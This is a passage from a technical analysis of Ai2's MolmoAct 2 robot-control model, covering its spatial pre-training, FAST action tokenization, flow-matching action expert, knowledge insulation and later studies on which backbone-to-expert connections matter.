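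Training on data related to a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee a better score, which complicates the suspicion that such data explains the gains. Ai2 trained the model on 580,000 RefSpatial examples, including 80,000 for pointing, but its RefSpatial score stayed at exactly 52.5. Molmo 2 was already ahead of the other models on that benchmark, though 52.5 left plenty of room to improve.

Molmo2-ER also failed to improve on two broader tests. Its score barely changed on ERQA, which Google's robotics team created, and fell by 2.2 points on OpenEQA, which tests freely worded answers about recorded tours of buildings. One possible reason is that many of the new examples have multiple-choice or template answers, so the model got less practice at composing its own. Another is that 1,500 steps of rehearsal weren't quite enough. Fang and colleagues test neither explanation. The results suggest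 that the training improved measuring and comparing positions more than open-ended reasoning about a scene.

The choice of tests is not fully independent either. Members of the MolmoAct 2 team co-wrote the Point-Bench, BLINK, SAT and Where2Place papers. Such overlap is common in a small field, and rivals came first on SAT and Where2Place.

### Spatial benchmarks in December 2026

The closed models in Ai2's comparison date from 2025, so the results don't show how Molmo2-ER compares with current ones. Ai2's newer model, Molmo 3, released on 3 December 2026, gives a better idea of the current state of the field. Ai2's *Molmo3* page on Hugging Face offers it in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Molmo 3*, presents it as a single model family for spatial reasoning and general image and video understanding, the same combination that the rehearsal stage was meant to preserve.

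The Japanese news site らぼまる's *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026) quotes Ai2's main results. Molmo 3 beats Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at estimating how far away a chosen point is and which way the surface there faces. It also leads the vision-language models that Ai2 tested at pointing across several views. For spatial and embodied questions, which make up most of the 13 older benchmarks, Ai2 claims only the best average among general-purpose open-weight models. This narrower claim suggests at least one closed model still does better on these questions.

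智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that the 8-billion-parameter version outperforms GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 13 categories and Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open-weight model, in all 13. These categories include depth and surface direction, so they are apparently not the 13 benchmarks Ai2 used for Molmo2-ER, and the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026), in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D*, notes that the headline numbers come from Ai2's own tests. One of these tests, Depth-Eval, combines 17 datasets.

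Small open models can therefore still beat the largest closed ones at measuring a scene when trained for it. But Molmo2-ER is no longer Ai2's best example of this, and the MolmoAct 2 models released in May don't benefit from the newer work.

### Does the spatial training improve control?

The model is trained on spatial questions in the hope that it will build internal estimates of position and depth to answer them, and reuse those estimates when it has to predict a movement. However, a model could learn to answer questions about distance without getting any better at moving an arm.

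Fang and colleagues tested this by training two robot controllers that differed only in the starting model, which was Molmo 2 for one and Molmo2-ER for the other. Both trained for 60,000 steps on LIBERO Long, the part of the simulated LIBERO benchmark with the longest tasks, and produced their movements as tokens. Neither had the action expert or any earlier robot training. The Molmo 2 version succeeded in 77.6% of trials and the Molmo2-ER version in 83.6%, so the spatial training removed about a quarter of the failures.

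Ai2's main LIBERO evaluation used 2,000 trials across four suites, an average of 500 per suite. If this experiment also used 500 trials per model, the 95% range for the difference is roughly 1 to 11 points. In that case, the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The range does not include variation between training runs, and Fang and colleagues report only one result for each model.

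The experiment is still the most direct evidence that the spatial data was worth adding, since it measures completed tasks instead of answers. It doesn't show which examples helped. Molmo2-ER had also trained for 21,500 more steps than Molmo 2. Training another version for the same number of extra steps on ordinary images would have shown how much the spatial content mattered.

The 6-point gain also may not carry over to the finished MolmoAct 2. The two controllers learned from a single simulated suite, so good initial features could make a large difference. The released model learns from over a thousand hours of robot recordings, which might teach a plain Molmo 2 much of the same geometry. Ai2 didn't run the full training from Molmo 2 for comparison. It also didn't try Qwen3-VL as the starting model, even though Qwen was much better at RoboSpatial's pointing questions.

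## How does a language model learn to predict movements?

Molmo2-ER can answer questions about a scene, but it can only write tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A two-arm YAM rig takes 30 commands a second, and each command has 14 numbers (six joints and a gripper on each arm), so one second of motion is 420 numbers. Ai2 taught the model to produce these numbers in a pre-training stage that keeps the language model's next-token objective and adds new tokens that represent movements. The resulting model is MolmoAct2-Pretrain.

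### Why one token per number works badly

The first MolmoAct gave every number its own token, chosen from 256 bins. On the YAM rig, that scheme would take 420 tokens for each second of motion. Generating that many tokens is slow, and the scheme also makes training less effective. A joint that takes ten seconds to cross its range moves less than one bin between commands, so the model can get most tokens right by repeating the previous value, without learning where the arm should go.

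Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, UC Berkeley and Stanford isolated this problem with a small experiment in *FAST* (2025). They trained a model to draw a smooth curve through four points and varied only how finely they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800 values. With binned values, the model did well at low sampling rates and got worse as the rate rose, until it just copied the first value. The curves were no harder at higher sampling rates, so the tokens were the likely cause. The group saw the same failure on real robots, where models trained on binned values made no progress at clearing a table with 20 commands a second or folding T-shirts with 50.

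### The FAST method

FAST compresses a chunk of movement before the model sees it, so that each token carries more information. In Ai2's version, a one-second chunk goes through five steps:

1. Scale each dimension of the command, such as the angle of one joint, so that its 1st percentile in the data becomes −1 and its 99th becomes 1.
2. Add zeros until every command has 32 numbers, whatever the robot.
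3. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each dimension over time. This rewrites a series of positions as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast.
4. Multiply the size of each wave by a constant and round it to a whole number.
5. Put all the whole numbers in one line and compress them with byte-pair encoding, which replaces common runs of numbers with single tokens.

For a dimension with $N$ scaled values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the transform in its usual normalised form gives the coefficients

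$$C_k = w_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}\right), \qquad w_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad w_{k>0} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}.$$

$C_0$ reflects the average position, $C_1$ a single sweep from one side to the other, and the later coefficients faster and faster wobbles. Suppose that one joint speeds up gently and then slows to a stop, and that a chunk has only eight commands. With the multiplier of 10 that Pertsch and colleagues use, the numbers are as follows:

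| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled position | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Coefficient | 0.68 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Times 10, rounded | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position after decoding | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Two of the eight coefficients are still nonzero after rounding because the motion is little more than an average position and one sweep. The joint never wobbles, so the coefficients for fast waves are small enough to round to zero. Sampling the same motion 30 times would give 30 coefficients, but nearly all the extra ones would also round to zero. A jerky motion, or a sudden stop against an object, would produce more nonzero coefficients.

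Rounding is the only step that loses information. In the example, it shifts the position by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.5% of the range. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but leave more non-zero coefficients, which would produce more tokens.

A YAM chunk has 30 × 32 = 960 coefficients at this point, and 540 of them are zeros from the padding. Byte-pair encoding starts with the individual numbers and repeatedly gives a new token to the most common neighbouring pair in the training data, so a long run of zeros shrinks to very few tokens. Language models also use this method to build words from letters. Ai2's vocabulary has 2,048 tokens.

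FAST starts the line with the slowest waves of all the joints, followed by the next slowest, so the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details. Pertsch and colleagues found that this order made robots move more stably than listing all of one joint's waves before the next joint's.

They counted the tokens for one second of motion in four datasets:

| Data | Numbers per command | Commands per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
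|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm, almost regardless of the command rate. If Ai2's version compresses equally well, a YAM chunk takes about 60 tokens instead of 420.

The cosine transform and the byte-pair encoding both help. When Pertsch and colleagues left out the byte-pair encoding, their robots did worse, though still better than with binning. The cosine transform still concentrated the useful information in a few numbers, but the model also had to predict hundreds of zeros.

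### What Ai2 changed

Fang and colleagues kept the method but retrained the tokenizer on public data. Retraining changes only the byte-pair vocabulary, since the cosine transform is a fixed formula. They sampled one million one-second sequences, 90% of them in equal parts from the YAM, SO-100/101 and DROID sets, and published the sequences, the tokenizer and, later, the training recipe.

The reason, according to Ai2's announcement, is that the data behind the original tokenizer was never openly released. Pertsch and colleagues list each dataset in the original mixture with its share, so Fang and colleagues' description of the mixture as "not fully specified" seems too strong. But outsiders lack most of the recordings themselves. About three-quarters of the mixture came from Physical Intelligence's own collection, and the rest from academic datasets such as DROID.

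Ai2 trained the tokenizer on a million short sequences, about 278 hours in all, cut from demonstrations in its robot datasets. The abstract of Ai2's technical report describes this data as "millions of trajectories", but the datasets contain only about 320,000 demonstrations, judging by the percentages that Fang and colleagues give for unique instructions.

Retraining the tokenizer probably did little for performance. Pertsch and colleagues found that their general-purpose tokenizer closely matched ones fitted to a single dataset, and Fang and colleagues report no comparison between the old tokenizer and the new one. Retraining was also easy, because Physical Intelligence's *FAST* page offers a function that fits a new vocabulary to any set of movements in seconds to minutes. Anyone could already download the original tokenizer's weights and code, though *MolmoAct2, in depth* (2026), an outside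 analysis, calls it a "closed" dependency. Ai2's contribution was to let others inspect the data and rebuild the vocabulary from scratch.

Newer tokenizers replace the fixed cosine waves with a neural network that learns its own compression. *FASTer* (2025) reports that this gives a better balance between accuracy and length, and it generates tokens in blocks to save time. With FAST, the model can also generate a sequence that unpacks to the wrong number of coefficients and so doesn't correspond to any movement. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes one learned tokenizer, OAT, whose sequences can always be decoded. Pertsch and colleagues had argued for the fixed transform because learned compression needs careful tuning for each dataset, and in their tests FAST matched or beat a learned alternative.

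### What the model reads

Each robot example begins with camera images, followed by a short text in ordinary English. For a YAM demonstration, the text contains the task (to put the red mug on the tray), the set-up ("bimanual yam robotic arms in molmoact2"), the robot's current state and the control mode ("absolute joint pose"). It ends with the question of what action the robot should take. A special token marks the start of the answer, and the model learns to continue with action tokens.

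The state consists of the current joint positions and gripper openings. Ai2 scales each value and assigns it to one of 256 bins, each with its own state token, so the state of a YAM rig takes 14 tokens. If a joint's range is 180 degrees, a bin covers about 0.7 degrees. Plain binning is good enough because, as Pertsch and colleagues point out, the model only reads the state and doesn't predict it.

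Ai2 leaves the gripper out of the percentile scaling, for both states and actions, when its signal is essentially open or closed. If such a gripper were open in more than 99% of the data, its 1st and 99th percentiles would be equal and there would be no range to scale.

To represent actions, Pertsch and colleagues reused the least common tokens in their language model's vocabulary. Ai2 instead added 2,048 action tokens, 256 state tokens and a few markers. These new tokens have no useful meaning at first, so the model has to learn what each one means from the demonstrations.

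Ai2 also tidies the wording of the task by removing labels left over from dataset management and standardising the punctuation. By default, the software for its RoboDojo version converts instructions to lower case and drops the final full stop to match the training data.

### Mixing different kinds of command

Some commands in the training data are joint angles, such as those for the YAM arms, and others are hand shifts, such as those for the WidowX arm. Fang and colleagues leave the commands as they are and call the different systems "dialects". To convert everything to one system, Ai2 would have needed a geometric model of every arm. A common frame would be especially hard to establish for the hobbyists' recordings because their set-ups are inconsistent.

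The tokenizer can handle both because it only encodes curves whose values mostly lie between −1 and 1. If the first number in a command is 0.5, a YAM arm moves its first joint to three-quarters of the way through its usual range. The WidowX instead shifts its hand along one axis by an amount three-quarters of the way up the usual range of shifts. The same token can appear in both cases. The model learns which tokens are likely given the images, the task, the state, the named robot and the control mode, so a token doesn't need to mean the same thing on every robot. After the model generates the tokens, the software decodes them into the right number of commands, removes the padding and uses that robot's percentiles to restore physical units.

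This arrangement makes it easy to add data but does little to help the model transfer skills between robots. Reaching for a mug produces one set of tokens when the movement is recorded as joint angles and an unrelated set when it is recorded as shifts of the hand. The model can therefore learn about reaching with a YAM arm from the WidowX recordings only through its shared processing of images and language. Fang and colleagues don't measure how much it learns this way.

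For most examples, the control mode adds no information beyond the robot's name, because the three main datasets all use joint angles. It matters more for a robot with two control modes, such as the Franka arm, which takes joint angles in DROID and hand shifts in the simulated LIBERO benchmark. One example in the technical report's appendix pairs DROID with hand shifts, but this is probably a mistake, because the training data and the released DROID version both use joint angles.

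Hugging Face's *MolmoAct2 Policy* guide warns that the SO-100/101 version of the model was trained on recordings that use an older joint calibration. Newer LeRobot software reverses the direction of one joint and moves the zero point of two joints by 90 degrees. Both calibrations count as "absolute joint pose", so that label in the prompt doesn't distinguish them, and without a correction the arm may move the wrong way. LeRobot's converted copy of the model includes the correction.

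### The training run

Ai2 used the same training objective for the robot recordings and the general images, video and text, so it could mix them freely. It trained the whole network, but updated the image encoder and the connector at half the language model's learning rate.

Ai2 shuffled the order of the cameras for each demonstration. If the overhead view always came first, the model could rely on that position to identify it and fail when a user connected the cameras in a different order. With shuffling, the model has to recognise each view from its content. Shuffling also suits the SO-100/101 recordings, whose camera layouts vary.

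Small random changes to the images serve a similar purpose. Ai2 cropped them to 95% of their height and width, rotated them by up to five degrees, varied the colours and blurred one in five. The commands stayed the same, so the model learned to tolerate a slightly moved camera or different lighting. To save space, Ai2 gave the model each view as a single image of 384 × 384 pixels, without the enlarged tiles that Molmo 2 can use for fine detail, so small or distant objects may be harder to make out.

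A text example may have a few hundred tokens, whereas a robot example with several cameras needs far more. Ai2 packed several examples into each sequence of up to 4,200 tokens, because padding the shorter ones with blanks would waste computation. Each data-loading process holds 48 examples and picks the combination that maximises $T + 30I$, where $T$ is the number of text tokens and $I$ the number of images, within the limits for both. A mask stops the model from using one example to predict another.

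Training ran for 200,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 25.6 million sequences in all. If every sequence were the maximum length, they would contain about 108 billion tokens, most of them input that the model isn't trained to predict.

The released MolmoAct 2 normally produces its movements with the action expert, but its language model first learns to write them as tokens. Fang and colleagues argue that training both parts together from the start would be needlessly difficult, because the model would have to learn the new tokens and a continuous controller at the same time. Experiments by Pertsch and colleagues offer some support. Their token-based version of π0 matched the continuous version with a fifth of the GPU-hours, and a token-based model trained on DROID followed instructions more closely than a continuous one. But they didn't test whether learning tokens first improves a model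 that later produces continuous output. Fang and colleagues' ablations don't include a model that skipped the token stage, so the size of its benefit is unknown. MolmoAct 2 can still answer in action tokens, but it has to generate them one at a time, and Ai2 uses the faster action expert by default.

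## How does the model produce continuous motion?

After pre-training, the model generates a movement one token at a time, and the tokenizer's rounding makes the movement slightly inexact. Ai2 therefore attached the action expert, a separate network that produces all the numbers in a chunk together, without rounding. The expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in ten steps. Ai2 attached it in a training stage called post-training, which produces the base model, MolmoAct2.

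### From noise to movement

If such a network is trained to output the chunk directly, with a penalty on the squared difference from the operator's movement, it learns to output the average of the movements that operators made in similar situations. If half of them steered the arm around the left side of a vase and half around the right, the average path goes through the vase.

Flow matching avoids this problem by training the network to improve a noisy movement instead. Let $a$ be a demonstrated chunk, scaled so that most of its values lie between −1 and 1. For each training example, the software draws a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. This time measures progress from noise to movement and has nothing to do with the robot's clock. The software then mixes the noise and the demonstration:

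$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the operator's movement. In between, $x_t$ travels along a straight line at a constant velocity:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = a - \epsilon.$$

The expert $f_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the context $c$, which consists of the images, the instruction, the robot's state and the other parts of the prompt. It learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error

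$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big(f_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (a - \epsilon)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for actual data and 0 for padding. Every chunk has room for 30 commands of 32 numbers each, or 960 numbers. A two-arm YAM chunk fills 420 of them, an SO-100 chunk 180, and a DROID chunk 120. Without the mask, seven-eighths of the targets for a DROID example would be padding.

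When the robot is running, there is no demonstration to mix in. The software draws fresh noise $z_0$, asks the expert for a velocity, and moves a tenth of the way at that velocity. It does this ten times:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \tfrac{1}{10}\, f_\theta\!\left(z_i, \tfrac{i}{10}, c\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 9.$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity in small steps. Suppose a chunk contains just one number, the noise is −0.4 and the right value is 0.8. The velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so each of the ten steps adds 0.12, and the last one reaches 0.8. If the joint's usual range is 0 to 180 degrees, the software converts this value to 162 degrees.

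The velocity stays constant here because there is only one right answer. Now suppose that operators chose 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, like the two ways around the vase. An ideally trained expert would then produce the following values from the same starting noise:

| Time $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.8 is right | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
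| Both 0.8 and −0.8 are right | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.48 | −0.80 |

At first, the noise contains no information about which answer is the target, so the expert predicts the average velocity and the value drifts toward zero. As $t$ grows, a negative value becomes much more likely to be a mixture with −0.8 than with 0.8, so the prediction shifts and the value ends at −0.8. A starting value of 0.4 would end at 0.8 instead. The random noise therefore determines which of the two answers the expert produces, and almost no starting value ends up halfway between them. Because the noise is random, the robot can move differently on two attempts at the same task.

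One demonstration can supply many training examples, each with different noise and a different time. Ai2 used four for each chunk in post-training, where memory was limited, and eight in fine-tuning. The extra examples add relatively little compute because the backbone, which makes up most of the model, processes the images and text once for all of them.

Fang and colleagues tested this choice on LIBERO. The model succeeded in 94.15% of trials with one example per chunk, 95.05% with two, 95.15% with four, and 95.90% with eight. If each test used 2,000 trials, like Ai2's main LIBERO evaluation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between one and eight is about 0.4 to 3.1 points. That interval doesn't include variation between training runs, since there was only one run per setting. The trend is also uneven, with two examples (92.2%) doing better than eight (89.8%) on the Long suite.

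### Inside the action expert

The language model in the backbone has 36 layers, and the action expert has 36 blocks, one for each layer. The noisy chunk enters the expert as a sequence of up to 30 commands, and the expert expands each command from 32 numbers to 768. Every block then performs three operations:

1. Self-attention combines information across the commands in the chunk, both earlier and later ones, so that they form a single coherent movement.
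2. Cross-attention brings in information about the scene and the task from the backbone layer at the same depth.
3. A small feed-forward network processes each command separately.

The expert adjusts all three operations based on the time $t$, because nearly pure noise needs different treatment from a nearly finished movement. It turns $t$ into numbers that rescale and shift each operation's input and control how much of its output to add. This design comes from the diffusion transformer (DiT), a type of network for generating images. After the last block, the expert converts each command back to 32 numbers, the predicted velocities. Ai2 set up this step to give velocities close to zero at the start of training, which makes a newly attached expert easier to train.

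Cross-attention uses the keys and values that each backbone layer has already computed for every token. A key determines which requests a token matches, and a value holds the information the token supplies. In MolmoAct 2, each token's key and value contain 1,024 numbers each at every layer, divided among eight heads that work in parallel. Two learned projections, $P_K$ and $P_V$, reduce the keys and values, respectively, to the expert's width of 768, which the expert divides into eight heads of 96 numbers.

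For each command in the chunk, the expert computes a query and compares it with all the keys. In block $\ell$, the result is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_\ell \tilde{K}_\ell^{\top}}{\sqrt{96}}\right)\tilde{V}_\ell, \qquad \tilde{K}_\ell = P_K K_\ell, \quad \tilde{V}_\ell = P_V V_\ell.$$

The product of a query and a key is large when they match. The softmax function turns these products into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For example, when the expert works on a command that closes the gripper, it could give most of the weight to image tokens that show the handle of a mug.

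During post-training, the backbone is still learning to predict action tokens, so the training sequence contains the correct tokens for the movement the expert has to produce. Ai2 hides these tokens from the expert because it could otherwise learn to copy the movement from them.

### What is new about the connection?

An expert could instead use only the backbone's final hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The final one is used to predict the next token, and it may have lost details that earlier layers represent clearly, such as the exact edge of an object. Fang and colleagues argue that using only this state compresses everything the backbone has computed into a single representation.

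The researchers compared three ways of connecting the two networks. For each, they attached a new expert to MolmoAct2-Pretrain and trained the model on LIBERO without the post-training stage.

| What the expert receives | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 97.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| Keys and values, each head projected separately | 95.8% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
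| Keys and values, all heads projected together (Ai2's choice) | 96.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 95.9% |

Ai2's choice scored 1.9 points higher than using the hidden state. If each version had 2,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 3.3 points, which is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit. The 1.1-point lead over separate projections could be due to chance.

The comparison also leaves the source of the benefit unclear. The hidden-state version appears to use only the last layer, although the description of the experiment doesn't say so. If so, Ai2's version differs both in using every layer and in using keys and values instead of hidden states. Testing hidden states from all 36 layers would have separated the two effects. Ai2 already had a model with that design, MolmoBot, which it trained on simulated demonstrations.

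Fang and colleagues present the layer-by-layer connection as a departure from the standard practice of giving the expert only the final hidden states. But *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits π0, released in 2024, with introducing an expert that uses the backbone's keys and values at every layer. Its successor, π0.5, kept the design. Diffusion transformers for robots aren't new either, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on them.

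The new part is how Ai2 combined these elements. In π0.5, the backbone and the expert have the same arrangement of attention heads, so the expert can use the stored keys and values as they are. It does this in the same attention operation that connects the commands to each other. MolmoAct 2 has a separate cross-attention step and learned projections, which let the expert have smaller heads and a different number of query heads than the backbone. This makes it easier to attach a small expert to an existing VLM, though the two still have the same number of layers. Ai2 didn't test π0's connection with the same backbone and data, so there is no evidence that MolmoAct 2's connection controls a robot better.

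### Should the expert's errors change the backbone?

Post-training lasted 100,000 steps and took 36 hours on 64 H100 processors. It used the same mixture of data as pre-training and added the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}.$$

The language-model loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ measures error in predicting text and action tokens, while the flow loss measures error in predicting the expert's continuous movements. Training adjusts each parameter using its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The expert's predictions depend on the backbone's keys and values, so training on the flow loss would normally change the backbone as well as the expert.

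Knowledge insulation, a method that researchers at Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, blocks this effect. The expert receives the same keys and values as before, but the software treats them as fixed numbers when it computes the gradients of the flow loss. If $\theta$ stands for the backbone's parameters, the two options are:

$$\text{with insulation: } \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \qquad\qquad \text{without: } \nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\right).$$

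Insulation is meant to protect the backbone's existing image and language abilities from a new expert's early errors. Because the expert starts with random parameters, these errors are large and carry little useful information, so they could damage those abilities. The drawback is that the backbone never learns directly which details the expert needs. It has to learn them by predicting action tokens, which describe the same movements.

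Ai2 used insulation in post-training and dropped it when fine-tuning the model for particular robots. Fang and colleagues say they saw no consistent benefit from it at the later stage. Their LIBERO results show why. Fine-tuning used only robot data, so the backbone could learn from the action tokens, the flow loss, both or neither:

| | Flow loss changes the backbone | Flow loss doesn't change the backbone |
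|---|---|---|
| Backbone predicts action tokens | 97.20% | 97.05% |
| Backbone doesn't predict action tokens | 96.95% | 93.05% |

The three higher scores differ by at most five successes in 2,000 trials, which is well within chance. In the remaining case, the backbone stays fixed and only the expert learns, and the failure rate rises from 2.8% to 6.95%. The backbone evidently has to adapt to the new task, but either source of information about movement is enough for that, at least on LIBERO.

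Fang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small additional matrices instead of the whole network. It scored 96.25%, less than a point below full fine-tuning, although it lost 2.8 points on the Long suite. LoRA is therefore a plausible choice for a laboratory without the resources to update all 5 billion parameters.

Post-training also seems to have helped. With the same connection and eight examples per chunk, the model scored 95.90% on LIBERO without post-training and 97.20% with it. The Long suite accounts for most of the improvement. The two scores come from different sets of experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

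None of these tests covers insulation during post-training, which is when Ai2 used it. They also don't measure whether insulation preserved the backbone's general knowledge, although that is the main reason for using the method.

### Retraining MolmoAct 2 in four ways

Hancock and colleagues, from Nvidia, Princeton and Stanford, ran a more direct test. They pointed out that the original work on knowledge insulation always trained the backbone on action tokens as well, so it couldn't show how much insulation contributed on its own. They trained MolmoAct 2 and their own re-implementation of π0.5 four times each, once for every combination of using or omitting action tokens and insulation.

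Hancock and colleagues built each version of MolmoAct 2 by adding a new action expert to Molmo2-ER and training for 300,000 steps on a close reconstruction of Ai2's data. They trained the backbone and the expert together from the start, whereas Ai2 had trained the backbone to predict action tokens before adding the expert. They then trained each version for another 1,000 steps, mostly on DROID, and tested it in PolaRiS, a simulator that reproduces real scenes.

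The three test tasks were stacking blocks on a tray, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a pan. Complete successes were rare, so the group measured progress instead. In the sponge task, for example, reaching the sponge, lifting it and placing it on the pan each counted for a third of the score. Each version attempted every task 50 times.

| How the backbone learned about movement | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 re-implementation |
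|---|---|---|
| Action tokens only (insulation) | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Action tokens and flow loss | 24.3% | 30.7% |
| Flow loss only | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Neither (insulation) | 14.5% | 10.3% |

Both models did worst when the backbone learned nothing about movement, as in Ai2's LIBERO results. But here it also mattered which source of information the backbone learned from. Training with Ai2's post-training combination, action tokens with insulation, led to much less progress than training with the flow loss alone. Adding action tokens to the flow loss lowered MolmoAct 2's score by 12 points, whereas on LIBERO it had made almost no difference. Hancock and colleagues don't establish the cause.

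The order of training seems to matter, so the results don't necessarily mean that Ai2 made a mistake. Ai2's released model also trained for 300,000 steps, first 200,000 on tokens and then 100,000 with the expert. After the same short adaptation to DROID and PolaRiS, it reached 32.9%, 11 points more than the version with tokens and insulation that learned everything at once. This gap is consistent with the idea that learning the tokens first prepared the backbone for the expert, though some of it may come from differences in the data. The released model scored 3.6 points below the best retrained version, but that difference is probably too small to rank them, with 150 attempts each and a single training run per version.

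The same paper tests Ai2's training order more closely, though on driving. Hancock and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter VLM for 100,000 steps on driving data that included action tokens, then added an expert and trained both for another 200,000 steps. In simulated traffic, the car completed 64.8% of its route with insulation and 64.6% without it. It caused a collision in 7.6% of runs with insulation and 11.7% without it.

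When the VLM and the expert learned together from the start, however, the car completed more of its route without insulation (70.3%, the best result of any version) than with it (60.0%). At-fault collisions were about equally common, at 9.0% without insulation and 8.7% with it.

Hancock and colleagues also checked whether insulation protected the VLM's other abilities. They had a separate model compare the VLM's explanations of its driving with reference answers. When both parts learned together with action tokens, 64.7% of the explanations passed with insulation and 64.9% without it. The other versions showed no consistent advantage for training with or without insulation. This is a narrow test, since a model could explain its driving well and still have lost other abilities.

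On balance, the study supports Ai2's decision to teach the backbone action tokens before adding the expert. Insulation looks harmless and possibly useful for models trained in that order, but the study gives little reason to think MolmoAct 2 needed it. A simpler recipe, with one stage and no action tokens, did at least as well in simulation. Someone rebuilding the model could reasonably try that recipe first, though nobody has yet compared the two on a real robot.

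### Does the expert need all 36 connections?

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examined which connections between the backbone and the expert affect the robot's movement in MolmoAct 2, π0.5 and MolmoBot. MolmoBot has the same number of layers as MolmoAct 2 and also supplies information to its expert at every layer. The study used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a different run.

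Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the objects are swapped. The researchers take what one backbone layer supplies to the expert in the second run and insert it into the first. If the arm heads to the right, the connection from that layer to the expert carries information about where to reach. A score of 0% means the change had no effect, and 100% means the arm's path shifted all the way to the path for reaching the other object. The researchers repeated the test with 13 pairs of objects.

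A few connections in the later middle of the network had most of the influence. In MolmoBot, replacing a single connection shifted the path by more than 50%, and replacing three neighbouring ones shifted it by almost 70%. The influence was more spread out in MolmoAct 2, where replacing the most influential connection shifted the path by nearly 30%, and replacing the most influential group of three shifted it by just over 40%.

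These connections mostly carry the target's location. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the layout but kept the target in the same place, replacing the connections shifted the path by at most 2.2%. The backbone therefore identifies and locates the object the instruction refers to, and passes the location to the expert. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a compatible result for MolmoBot, whose backbone represents the gripper's position most clearly at layer 20 and the target's at layer 21. The expert depends most on layers 23 to 25, which come just after.

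The researchers then removed most of MolmoBot's cross-attention blocks and tested the smaller models on 3,000 simulated episodes:

| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | original model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | from the start | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | from the start | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | 50,000 further steps | 45.1% |
| Layer 24 | 50,000 further steps | 44.5% |
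| Layer 12 | 50,000 further steps | 17.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of less than two points, so three connections did about as well as 36, and even one did nearly as well. The choice of layer was crucial, as the result for layer 12 shows. With three connections, each chunk took 33% less computation, and the time on an H100 fell from 311 to 209 milliseconds. Part of the saving comes from stopping the backbone early, since the expert no longer uses the backbone's last ten layers.

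A small test on a real robot gave a similar result for π0.5. The model succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts with all 18 connections and 67 of 100 with three. Using three connections reduced computation by only about 5%, because π0.5's expert already required little computation.

This evidence supports giving the expert access to layers before the last one. In MolmoAct 2, replacing the contents of the last nine layers had almost no effect on where the arm reached, so the final hidden state is probably a poor source of information about where to reach. But the results weaken Ai2's case for connecting every layer, because most of the connections in MolmoBot and π0.5 added computation without making the robot measurably more successful.

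The researchers didn't remove any connections from MolmoAct 2. Doing so might hurt its performance more than it hurt MolmoBot's, because the influence of its layers is less concentrated. It would probably also save less computation, because MolmoAct 2 stores the projected keys and values and reuses them, whereas MolmoBot's expert projects the backbone's output again at each of the ten flow-matching steps. The patching tests covered only the first moment of each task, before the arm reaches for anything. A grasp may depend on other layers, although the smaller MolmoBot models could still complete whole tasks.

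## What does the depth-reasoning version add?

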